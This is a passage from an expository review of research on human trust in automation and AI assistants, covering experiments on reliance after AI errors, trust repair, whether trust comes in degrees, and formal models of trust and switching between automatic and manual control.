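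Students answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers chose which answer the assistant argued for in each conversation. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

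| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students did not learn it | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students learned it | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students did not learn it | 38% | – | 48% |

Errors reduced reliance only when students found out about them. Students who were not shown the correct answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the best evidence, because it assigned 420 students at random to groups with and without feedback. Its last question was also one that the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, so every student who switched to the assistant's answer gave up a correct one.

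The experiments had no period of good advice after the errors, so they do not show whether reliance recovers. In the first experiment, students accepted the always-wrong assistant's answer in 35 per cent of disagreements in the fourth conversation and in 61 per cent in the fifth. This increase may not be a recovery, because the students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and people are easier to persuade when they are unsure.

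These errors led to little more than wrong answers in an experiment, but learning of them still reduced the students' reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch a tool draw ten diagrams from another person's instructions and fail once, three times or five times. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

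So people relied less on the tool after errors that had not harmed them. Muir and Moray found something similar with harmless pump errors, but their operators had maintained output by correcting for the pump. The people in the diagram experiment made no corrections and used the errors as evidence about their own chances.

Participants made rather little use of that evidence. A bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent prize fits an expected success rate of 54 per cent, and a bid of 21 cents fits one of 42 per cent. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had fallen from 90 to 50 per cent. Participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. They did not see their results until the end, so this experiment could not show a recovery either.

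Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to damage trust more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. People's bids to use the AI hardly differed, at 23 and 25 cents. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, so those expectations did not quite match the bids.

### Recovery after an AI error

An experiment on the timing of errors gives indirect evidence about recovery. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were checking images for the military or for a social media company. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. Most participants saw it wrongly flag one harmless image as dangerous, at the start, at the end or at a random point. Those who saw the error first then saw 13 correct results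 before they rated their trust. Both the timing and the severity of the error affected trust, and the order of results mattered especially in the low-risk setting. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could influence users by making a sequence end well. Each person rated trust only once, so the experiment did not track how any individual's trust fell and recovered.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a 2025 experiment, tracked people's trust in a robot that delivered materials and gathered information for construction work. Average trust rose from 65.3 before people worked with the robot to 76.5 after its first success. It fell to about 57 when a delivery failed, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologised and displayed a sad face. In the second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and recovered to 61.0. The robot regained 44 per cent of the lost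 trust the first time and about 34 per cent the second.

To test whether an apology helps, researchers need to compare it with silence. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports such a comparison, using an AI assistant that guided people through building LEGO cars. Trust improved when the assistant told people about its mistakes rather than staying silent, and telling them early tended to work better. The assistant's manner can matter too. In a seven-round investment game in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), failures damaged trust less, and trust was easier to repair, when the chatbot behaved like a friend rather than a servant.

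### What conversation changes

Operators' trust in Muir and Moray's pump could fall or recover only in response to the milk it delivered and the flow it displayed. A chatbot can also give reasons for a wrong answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received only a one-line hint from the assistant adopted its answer 17 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation. A good record increased reliance on both hints and conversation, and on the researchers' main measure the increase was not significantly smaller for hints. Students learned, in part, how often the assistant had been right, much as an operator learns how reliable a pump is.

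People may also judge whether a machine that talks is honest. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people took a chatbot's willingness to correct itself as a sign of honesty and saw its error as a mistake made in good faith. Even so, some did not return to their earlier level of trust, and some decided that its previous friendliness had been manipulation. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes whether people think the system is sincere. Barber's idea of fiduciary responsibility was hard to apply to a pump, but it is more relevant to chatbots because people judge their sincerity, whether or not they have motives.

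People are not good at telling an honest mistake from deliberate deception, though. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had encountered the always-wrong assistant rated accidental error and intentional misleading as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The distinction matters for repairing trust. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues from research on trust between people that an explanation can help after a failure of competence, but that a failure of integrity needs a different response.

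### Many tasks and no gauge

The early experiments measured trust in a pump with one job. A general AI assistant may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, so a single trust rating combines many expectations. Users seem to know this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people's experiences with false statements by chatbots, 49 per cent said their trust had not changed, 20 per cent reported a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Many described trust that depended on the occasion. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. Lee and See's term for trust that varies in this way is high functional specificity.

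An assistant's user also has nothing like the vat level to check its answers against. Lee and Moray's equation works only if the operator learns of the plant's performance and faults. An equation of this kind, using the always-wrong assistant's true record, would predict a clear loss of trust after four errors. Students who never learned the correct answers showed no such drop in how often they followed its advice. The equation might still work if it used only the errors people notice, but none of these experiments fitted such an equation.

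People who know a subject can partly judge for themselves whether an AI system's advice is right. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with 21 invented cases, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones before anyone told them which were wrong. Their trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues could also spot some errors. In their first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, they gave way to the assistant in 84 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On the final questions, which they had felt unsure about, they gave way about as often whether the assistant was right or wrong, with no significant difference between the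 two.

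## Whether trust comes in degrees

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who consulted an AI assistant either adopted its answer or kept their own. Such choices make trust look all-or-nothing, but it looks like a matter of degree when people rate it, as Muir and Moray's operators did by marking their trust in the pump anywhere on a line.

In their survey of models of human operators, Wang and Pinto side with the ratings, writing that the 1996 milk-plant experiments showed that trust is "not a binary variable" and has "multiple and possibly continuous levels". Trust has multiple levels if there is even one between trusting and not trusting, but "continuous" is a much stronger claim, because it means that there is always another level between any two. The number of levels matters to the engineers they were writing for, who need a model of the pilot, with trust, workload and boredom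 as hidden states, to show that an aircraft and its pilot are safe together. A computer can check every case far more easily if a state has two values than if it has infinitely many.

The claim could be about any of three things:

- Ratings: people give answers between the extremes when researchers ask how far they trust a machine.
- Attitude: the state of mind behind the ratings varies in degree.
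- Behaviour: people rely on the machine to a greater or lesser extent.

Ratings and behavior do not necessarily show whether trust itself comes in degrees. Someone who simply trusts a pump may still mark their trust at 80 because the researcher has given them a scale to fill in. An operator with only moderate trust in the pump still has to either leave it on or turn it off.

### Marks on a line

Trust in the simulated pump was highest when its control was exact, lower with a constant error and lowest with a variable one. These three different averages don't rule out an attitude with only two values, because an average can take a value that no single operator has. Suppose that each of six operators marks 85 for a pump they trust and 25 for one they don't. If all six trust the exact pump, four trust the one with a constant error and two trust the one with a variable error, the averages are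 85, 65 and 45, even though no operator has an intermediate level of trust.

Each operator's own marks are better evidence of whether trust comes in degrees. An operator who rates nine pumps and either trusts or distrusts each one should produce two clusters of marks, while an operator whose trust comes in degrees should spread them out.

Even a wide spread would not show that trust is continuous, because nobody marks a line with perfect consistency. Suppose that trust has five levels, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 millimetres along the line, and that marks scatter around each level with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If all five levels are equally common, marks at 40, halfway between two levels, will be only about 3 per cent rarer than marks at 50. Out of 216 marks, one for every run in the first experiment, about 11 would fall in a 5-millimetre stretch centred on each of these points,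 so the five levels would look like a continuum.

The same scatter limits how many levels of trust a researcher can tell apart. Two marks by one operator would have to differ by about 28 millimetres for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so a researcher could distinguish only three or four levels from single marks. Averaging several marks would distinguish more, if the operator's trust stayed the same while making them. A single rating on Lee and Moray's scale from 1 to 10 could not have shown more than ten levels, however finely their operators' trust varied.

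Rating trust on a line may also produce degrees that the trust itself doesn't have. An operator who either trusts a pump or doesn't might use the line to report how sure they are, or how well the last run went. But people also describe their trust in terms of degree. In the 2025 study of false statements by chatbots, some people reported a slight loss of trust and others a significant one.

Ratings after every trial, like those Yang and colleagues collected, allow a stricter test. If trust has only two values, a person's ratings should stay roughly level for many trials and then jump, whereas if it is graded, they should drop a little after most failures. The larger average effect that Yang and colleagues found for failures fits both patterns, because each person's trust could have fallen further or more people's trust could have switched from high to low.

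### Ten operators and one switch

Parasuraman and Riley define the use of automation as voluntarily turning it on or off, so at any moment an operator is either using it or not. Average use across a group can still change gradually, even if each operator switches abruptly.

Suppose two groups of ten operators run the same pump, and all of them have the same trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each operator leaves the pump in automatic mode as long as trust is above a personal threshold, such as their confidence in their own manual control. In the first group, the thresholds are spaced 5 points apart, from 35 to 80. In the second, they cluster in the middle, at 45, 50, 53, 55, 56, 58, 59, 61, 65 and 70. The pump gets steadily worse, and trust falls by 10 points per trial.

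| Trial | Trust (all operators) | In automatic mode, evenly spaced thresholds | In automatic mode, clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 62 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 52 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 42 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 32 | 0% | 0% |

Average use falls in a straight line in the evenly spaced group and along an S-shaped curve in the clustered one, but no single operator's use follows either shape. The operator with a threshold of 60, for example, uses automatic mode all the time for three trials and never after that.

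The same averages would appear if trust had only two values and the operators stopped trusting the pump at different times. A graph of average use therefore can't show whether trust is graded with a threshold or simply on or off.

A series of small faults might show whether trust is graded. Suppose an operator's trust is 82 and they take over when it falls below 55. A small fault lowers trust to 62, and the operator stays in automatic mode. An identical fault soon afterwards lowers it to 42, and the operator takes over. If trust is graded, operators still in automatic mode should be more likely to switch at the second fault than operators were at the first. If trust has only two values and every fault has the same chance of ending it, they should be no more likely to switch at the second. The test works only if operators switch as soon as they stop trusting the pump. If some delay, switches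 caused by the first fault may be attributed to the second.

Reliance can also vary by degree. Lee and See call it "often a more graded process" and treat it as on or off only to simplify their discussion. Lee and Moray's plant had three automatic controllers, so an operator could use none, one, two or all of them. Railway signallers who left automatic route setting on still spent part of their time intervening. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* suggests that researchers could in theory infer an air traffic controller's trust from how often, how quickly or how accurately the controller interacts with the automation, but they would first have to establish how these measures relate to trust.

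The share of time an operator uses automation may still result from many yes-or-no decisions. For example, a signaller who steps in for one train out of ten may trust the system completely with the other nine and not at all with that one.

Unlike a switch, a bid lets a person name any amount in a single decision. In the 2026 diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, average bids to use an AI tool fell gradually as the number of errors rose. This looks more like graded reliance than any record of switch use does, but the average could also have fallen because a few more people bid nothing.

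### Trust as a probability

A mark of 80 on Muir and Moray's line has no unit. One way to give it a meaning is to treat trust as a subjective probability, a person's own estimate of how likely something is. Lee and See quote a definition from Rempel and colleagues that relates trust to the subjective probability a person assigns to future events. On this reading, a trust of 0.8 in a pump means that the operator expects it to deliver the right flow eight times out of ten. Probability runs continuously from 0 to 1, and calibration can be measured by subtraction. If the pump delivers correctly 95 times out of 100, the operator's trust is 0.15 too low.

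This also helps explain how some air traffic controllers can think of a tool as either working or not and still trust it to a degree. They can be more or less confident that it will work on a given occasion.

According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, controllers will not use a tool again if it fails in a critical manner. A tiny increase in their estimate of the probability of failure may be enough to cause this, without a complete loss of trust. Suppose that the tool saves a controller one unit of effort each time, and that a failure adds 1,000 units. The tool is worth using only if the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. If a failure raises a controller's estimate of that probability from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, they should stop using the tool, even though their trust that it will work has fallen only from 0.9995 to 0.998.

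Treating trust as the probability that a machine performs correctly is a problem because that probability depends on what counts as correct. A pump might always deliver 22 litres a second when the operator asks for 20. An operator who knows this should give the pump a trust of 0 if "correct" means within 5 per cent of the request, but 1 if it means within 15 per cent.

A single probability also leaves out how much experience it is based on, which models using a Beta distribution include. It doesn't include what the operator stands to lose either, although vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust.

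In 1998 Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed a model of trust in decision aids, which are programs that recommend an action. As Wang and Pinto summarise it, trust is an argument about how the system will perform in a particular context. Numerically, it is a probability distribution for the correctness of the system's actions, given the system and the situation.

For example, a pump might deliver the right flow 98 per cent of the time when the vat is well filled, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is nearly empty. If the vat is nearly empty a tenth of the time, the pump delivers the right flow about 94 per cent of the time overall. An operator with a single trust level of 0.94 is calibrated on average, but trusts the pump slightly too little when the vat is well filled and far too much when it is nearly empty. If this operator takes over only when trust is below 0.8, they will never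 take over, even when the vat is nearly empty.

Cohen and colleagues saw such temporary, local errors as the real problem with decision aids, rather than a lasting tendency to trust too much or too little. Users make these errors because they don't understand which conditions lead to good or bad performance. Lee and See cite the same work for their idea of resolution.

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues that support this view. University students using an automated aid for combat identification performed better when the researchers had told them in which conditions the aid was likely to make errors.

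If trust depends on the situation, it can fall suddenly without the operator changing their mind about the machine. An operator who understands the pump will have a trust of 0.98 when the vat is full, 0.60 when it is nearly empty and 0.98 again after a refill, without learning anything new about the pump. An overall rating of trust mixes these values, in proportions that probably depend on which situation the operator has in mind.

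### Sticky choices from continuous trust

Gao and Lee showed how trust that varies continuously can lead to abrupt choices. They started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person weighing two options keeps shifting attention between the options' possible consequences. The person's preference builds up or reverses as their attention shifts, and they choose when it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

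Their model repeats five steps:

1. The operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is: *B*(*n*) = *B*(*n*−1) + [*C*(*n*−1) − *B*(*n*−1)] / *b*. Here *C* is the true capability, and *b* is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for an unclear one.
2. Trust moves towards the belief: *T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n*−1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + *e*(*n*). The weight *s* sets how quickly it moves, and *e* is a random disturbance.
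3. Self-confidence, *S*, moves in the same way towards the operator's belief about their own manual control.
4. The preference for automatic control is *T*(*n*) − *S*(*n*).
5. An operator in automatic mode changes to manual when the preference falls below −*θ*, and one in manual mode changes back when it rises above *θ*. In between, the operator stays in the current mode.

The table shows one operator with *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27, both taken from Gao and Lee's simulation. The other numbers are invented. Self-confidence stays at 0.60, the display is perfectly clear, and there is no random disturbance. The operator sees a fault from the second step to the fourth.

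| Step | Belief about the controller | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.30 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.40 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | +0.13 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.81 | +0.21 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | +0.26 | Manual |
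| 9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.28 | Automatic |

The operator leaves the controller on when trust has fallen to 0.50, but keeps it off when trust has risen to 0.86. A researcher who recorded only whether the controller was on or off would find two abrupt changes. One who also compared this with the trust ratings might conclude that trust hardly matters, because the operator sometimes uses manual control when trust is high.

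While running the plant by hand, this operator can see that the controller works again. Lee and Moray's operators could not, which may be why their trust did not fully recover. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who cannot see this receives no new evidence after taking over, and their belief drifts slowly back to its starting level. If the belief closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, a rate that Gao and Lee tried, the operator in the table returns to automatic mode more than 160 steps after taking over, instead of six. Random disturbances would make the return earlier. Gao and Lee suggest that people in other experiments may have returned to repaired automation immediately because they could see it working.

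They simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared the results with data from the juice plant. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four experimental conditions. In one condition, they also changed the settings one at a time and found that the threshold was essential. The fit was 79 per cent with a threshold of 0.27. With no threshold, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within each trial, and the fit was 6 per cent. With a threshold of about 0.7, the operators never changed their first decision, and the fit was 4 per cent.

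Gradual changes in trust mattered much less. When *s* is 1, trust follows belief immediately and has no memory of its own, yet the fit was still 77 per cent. With a perfectly clear display, belief follows capability immediately, and the fit was 80 per cent. Gao and Lee changed only one setting at a time, so slow changes in belief could make up for quick changes in trust, and the reverse. Still, the operators' choices are weak evidence of whether trust itself changes gradually. The ratings are better evidence, since the operators' average ratings correlated with the model's trust at 0.73 to 0.90.

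The simulated operators also reproduced an S-shaped curve. On the curve that Gao and Lee fitted, the chance of automatic control is 61 per cent when trust equals self-confidence, 95 per cent when trust is 0.5 higher and 11 per cent when it is 0.5 lower. In the example of the ten operators, average use changed smoothly because their thresholds differed. Gao and Lee gave all their simulated operators the same threshold, so the smoothness came from random fluctuations within each operator.

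The model can't prove that trust is continuous, because Gao and Lee assumed it was. They set some of the model's five free parameters by searching for a good fit, and they did not compare the model with a version that had two or five levels of trust.

### Models with only two levels

Some engineers model trust in discrete levels rather than on a continuum. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used only two, low and high. They wanted a computer to adjust how much information it showed people according to their trust and workload. Participants searched 15 buildings in each of three simulated missions. Before each search, a robot reported whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants who wore light armour and met gunmen lost a further 20 seconds. Constantly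 asking people about their trust would have been impractical, so the computer estimated trust from whether they accepted the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond.

Using only two levels of trust keeps the number of unknowns manageable. In the model, the chance of moving between levels depends on the robot's report, whether its previous report was right, and which of three amounts of information it shows. These make 12 combinations, so the model needs 24 probabilities with two levels of trust, but would need 240 with five and 1,080 with ten. Each participant made only 45 decisions, so with more levels there would be very little data for estimating each probability.

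The computer's estimate of trust can still take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 95 per cent of recommendations when their trust is high and 40 per cent when it is low. The computer starts with a 0.70 probability that someone's trust is high. If the person rejects a recommendation, Bayes' rule gives

0.70 × 0.05 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.16

If the person accepts it, the probability rises to 0.85. In the model, the person's trust is always either low or high, and these figures measure the computer's uncertainty about which it is, not a degree of trust.

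High and low trust may be the two sides of a threshold. If only time counts, light armour is the better choice when the chance of meeting gunmen is below 20 per cent, because the expected loss is then less than the 4 seconds that light armour saves. Someone who thinks the robot is right three times out of four will see a 25 per cent chance of meeting gunmen when it reports none, so they should reject its advice to wear light armour. When it reports gunmen, they will see a 75 per cent chance, so they should accept its advice to wear heavy armour.

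This person's trust in the robot never changes, but they accept one recommendation and reject the other. In the model, acceptance depends only on whether trust is low or high, so the model can represent this person only as someone whose trust rises and falls with the robot's reports.

That is a serious weakness in a theory of what trust is, but less so in a tool for choosing a display. Akash and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the information with an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that such adjustments could optimise the joint performance of person and machine. Similarly, a thermostat can control a room's temperature by detecting only whether the room is too cold, although temperature is continuous. The 2025 model with switched linear equations is a compromise because it keeps trust continuous but changes its coefficients abruptly between modes.

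### Low trust and distrust

It is unclear what the low end of a trust scale measures. Muir and Moray's scale began at "none at all", and a newcomer with no opinion of the pump might mark a point near that end, as might an operator who is sure the pump will flood the vat. One scale is enough if distrust is just very low trust, but if distrust is a separate attitude, researchers need to ask about both.

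In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) examined the question by studying words related to trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them collect 96 such words, and 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some raters thought about trust in machines, some about trust between people, and some about trust in general.

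For machines, the correlation between words' average ratings for trust and for distrust was −0.95, and the other two correlations were about the same. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Their method could have produced a different result. They modelled it on a study by Zhang, Helander and Drury of comfort and discomfort, which they cite as apparent opposites that involve very different things.

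But people's ratings of words show what the words mean, not what an operator feels. "Love" and "hate" are opposites, yet a person can feel both towards the same relative. An operator may expect a pump to work well on most days and still suspect that it will one day fail disastrously. A single mark in the middle of a rating scale would hide both feelings.

Researchers still widely use a questionnaire that came out of Jian and colleagues' work. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe it as having two dimensions, trust and distrust. Answers can form two groups because people hold two attitudes, or because they respond differently to positively and negatively worded statements. Researchers could check this by asking the same operators to rate both trust and distrust before and after a fault. If distrust always rises by as much as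 trust falls, the distrust rating adds no information.

"Distrust" has another sense on Lee and See's calibration graph, where it means less trust than the automation deserves. An operator whose trust in a pump is 70 when the pump deserves 95 distrusts it in this sense, although most people would say the operator trusts it fairly well.

A person may not have a single level of trust. Cui and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire, with statements about the three bases of trust in Lee and See's scheme: performance, process and purpose. When people judged products they had not used, such as highly automated cars, their answers formed two groups. When they judged products they had used, such as phone navigation, their answers formed three groups that matched the scheme. Experience may teach people to separate the three bases, but the two sets of products also differed, and that may explain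 the result instead.

If people do separate the bases of trust, their overall level of trust depends on the choice of questions. Suppose someone scores a product's performance at 6 out of 7 and its purpose at 2. The average is 4 if there are as many questions on purpose as on performance, but 4.7 if there are twice as many on performance.

### Is trust a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in 2004. According to Wang and Pinto, they criticised trust, complacency, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) as "folk" models that appeal to common sense but have little scientific basis.

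Trust can become an empty explanation if the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, a researcher might say that an operator left a pump in automatic mode because the operator trusted it, when the only evidence of that trust is that the operator left the pump in automatic mode. "Trust" is then only another name for the behaviour, and no observation could count against the explanation.

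In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust, workload and situation awareness by pointing to a large body of experimental results, computational models and psychological theory. For trust, the experiments on simulated plants answer the charge of circularity, because operators rated their trust separately from choosing a mode. Such ratings can fail to predict the choice, as they did in Jieun Lee's second repetition of the milk-plant experiment. That result counts against the idea that trust guides use, but it also shows that the idea can be tested.

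Wang and Pinto accept that hidden states such as trust are controversial and hard to define precisely or measure directly, but consider such states useful in models for designing and testing systems. An engineer can accept this without believing that the number in the model corresponds to anything in the operator's mind.

Treating trust as a matter of degree gives critics more to test. If researchers class operators only as trusting or not trusting, and infer which from whether they choose automatic or manual control, the term "trust" adds nothing to a record of those choices. Graded trust should also affect what operators do before they switch. An operator whose trust has fallen from 82 to 62 should check the vat more often while the pump is still in automatic mode, and should take over after a smaller fault than before. Experimenters could test both predictions by recording where operators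 look and varying the size of the next fault.
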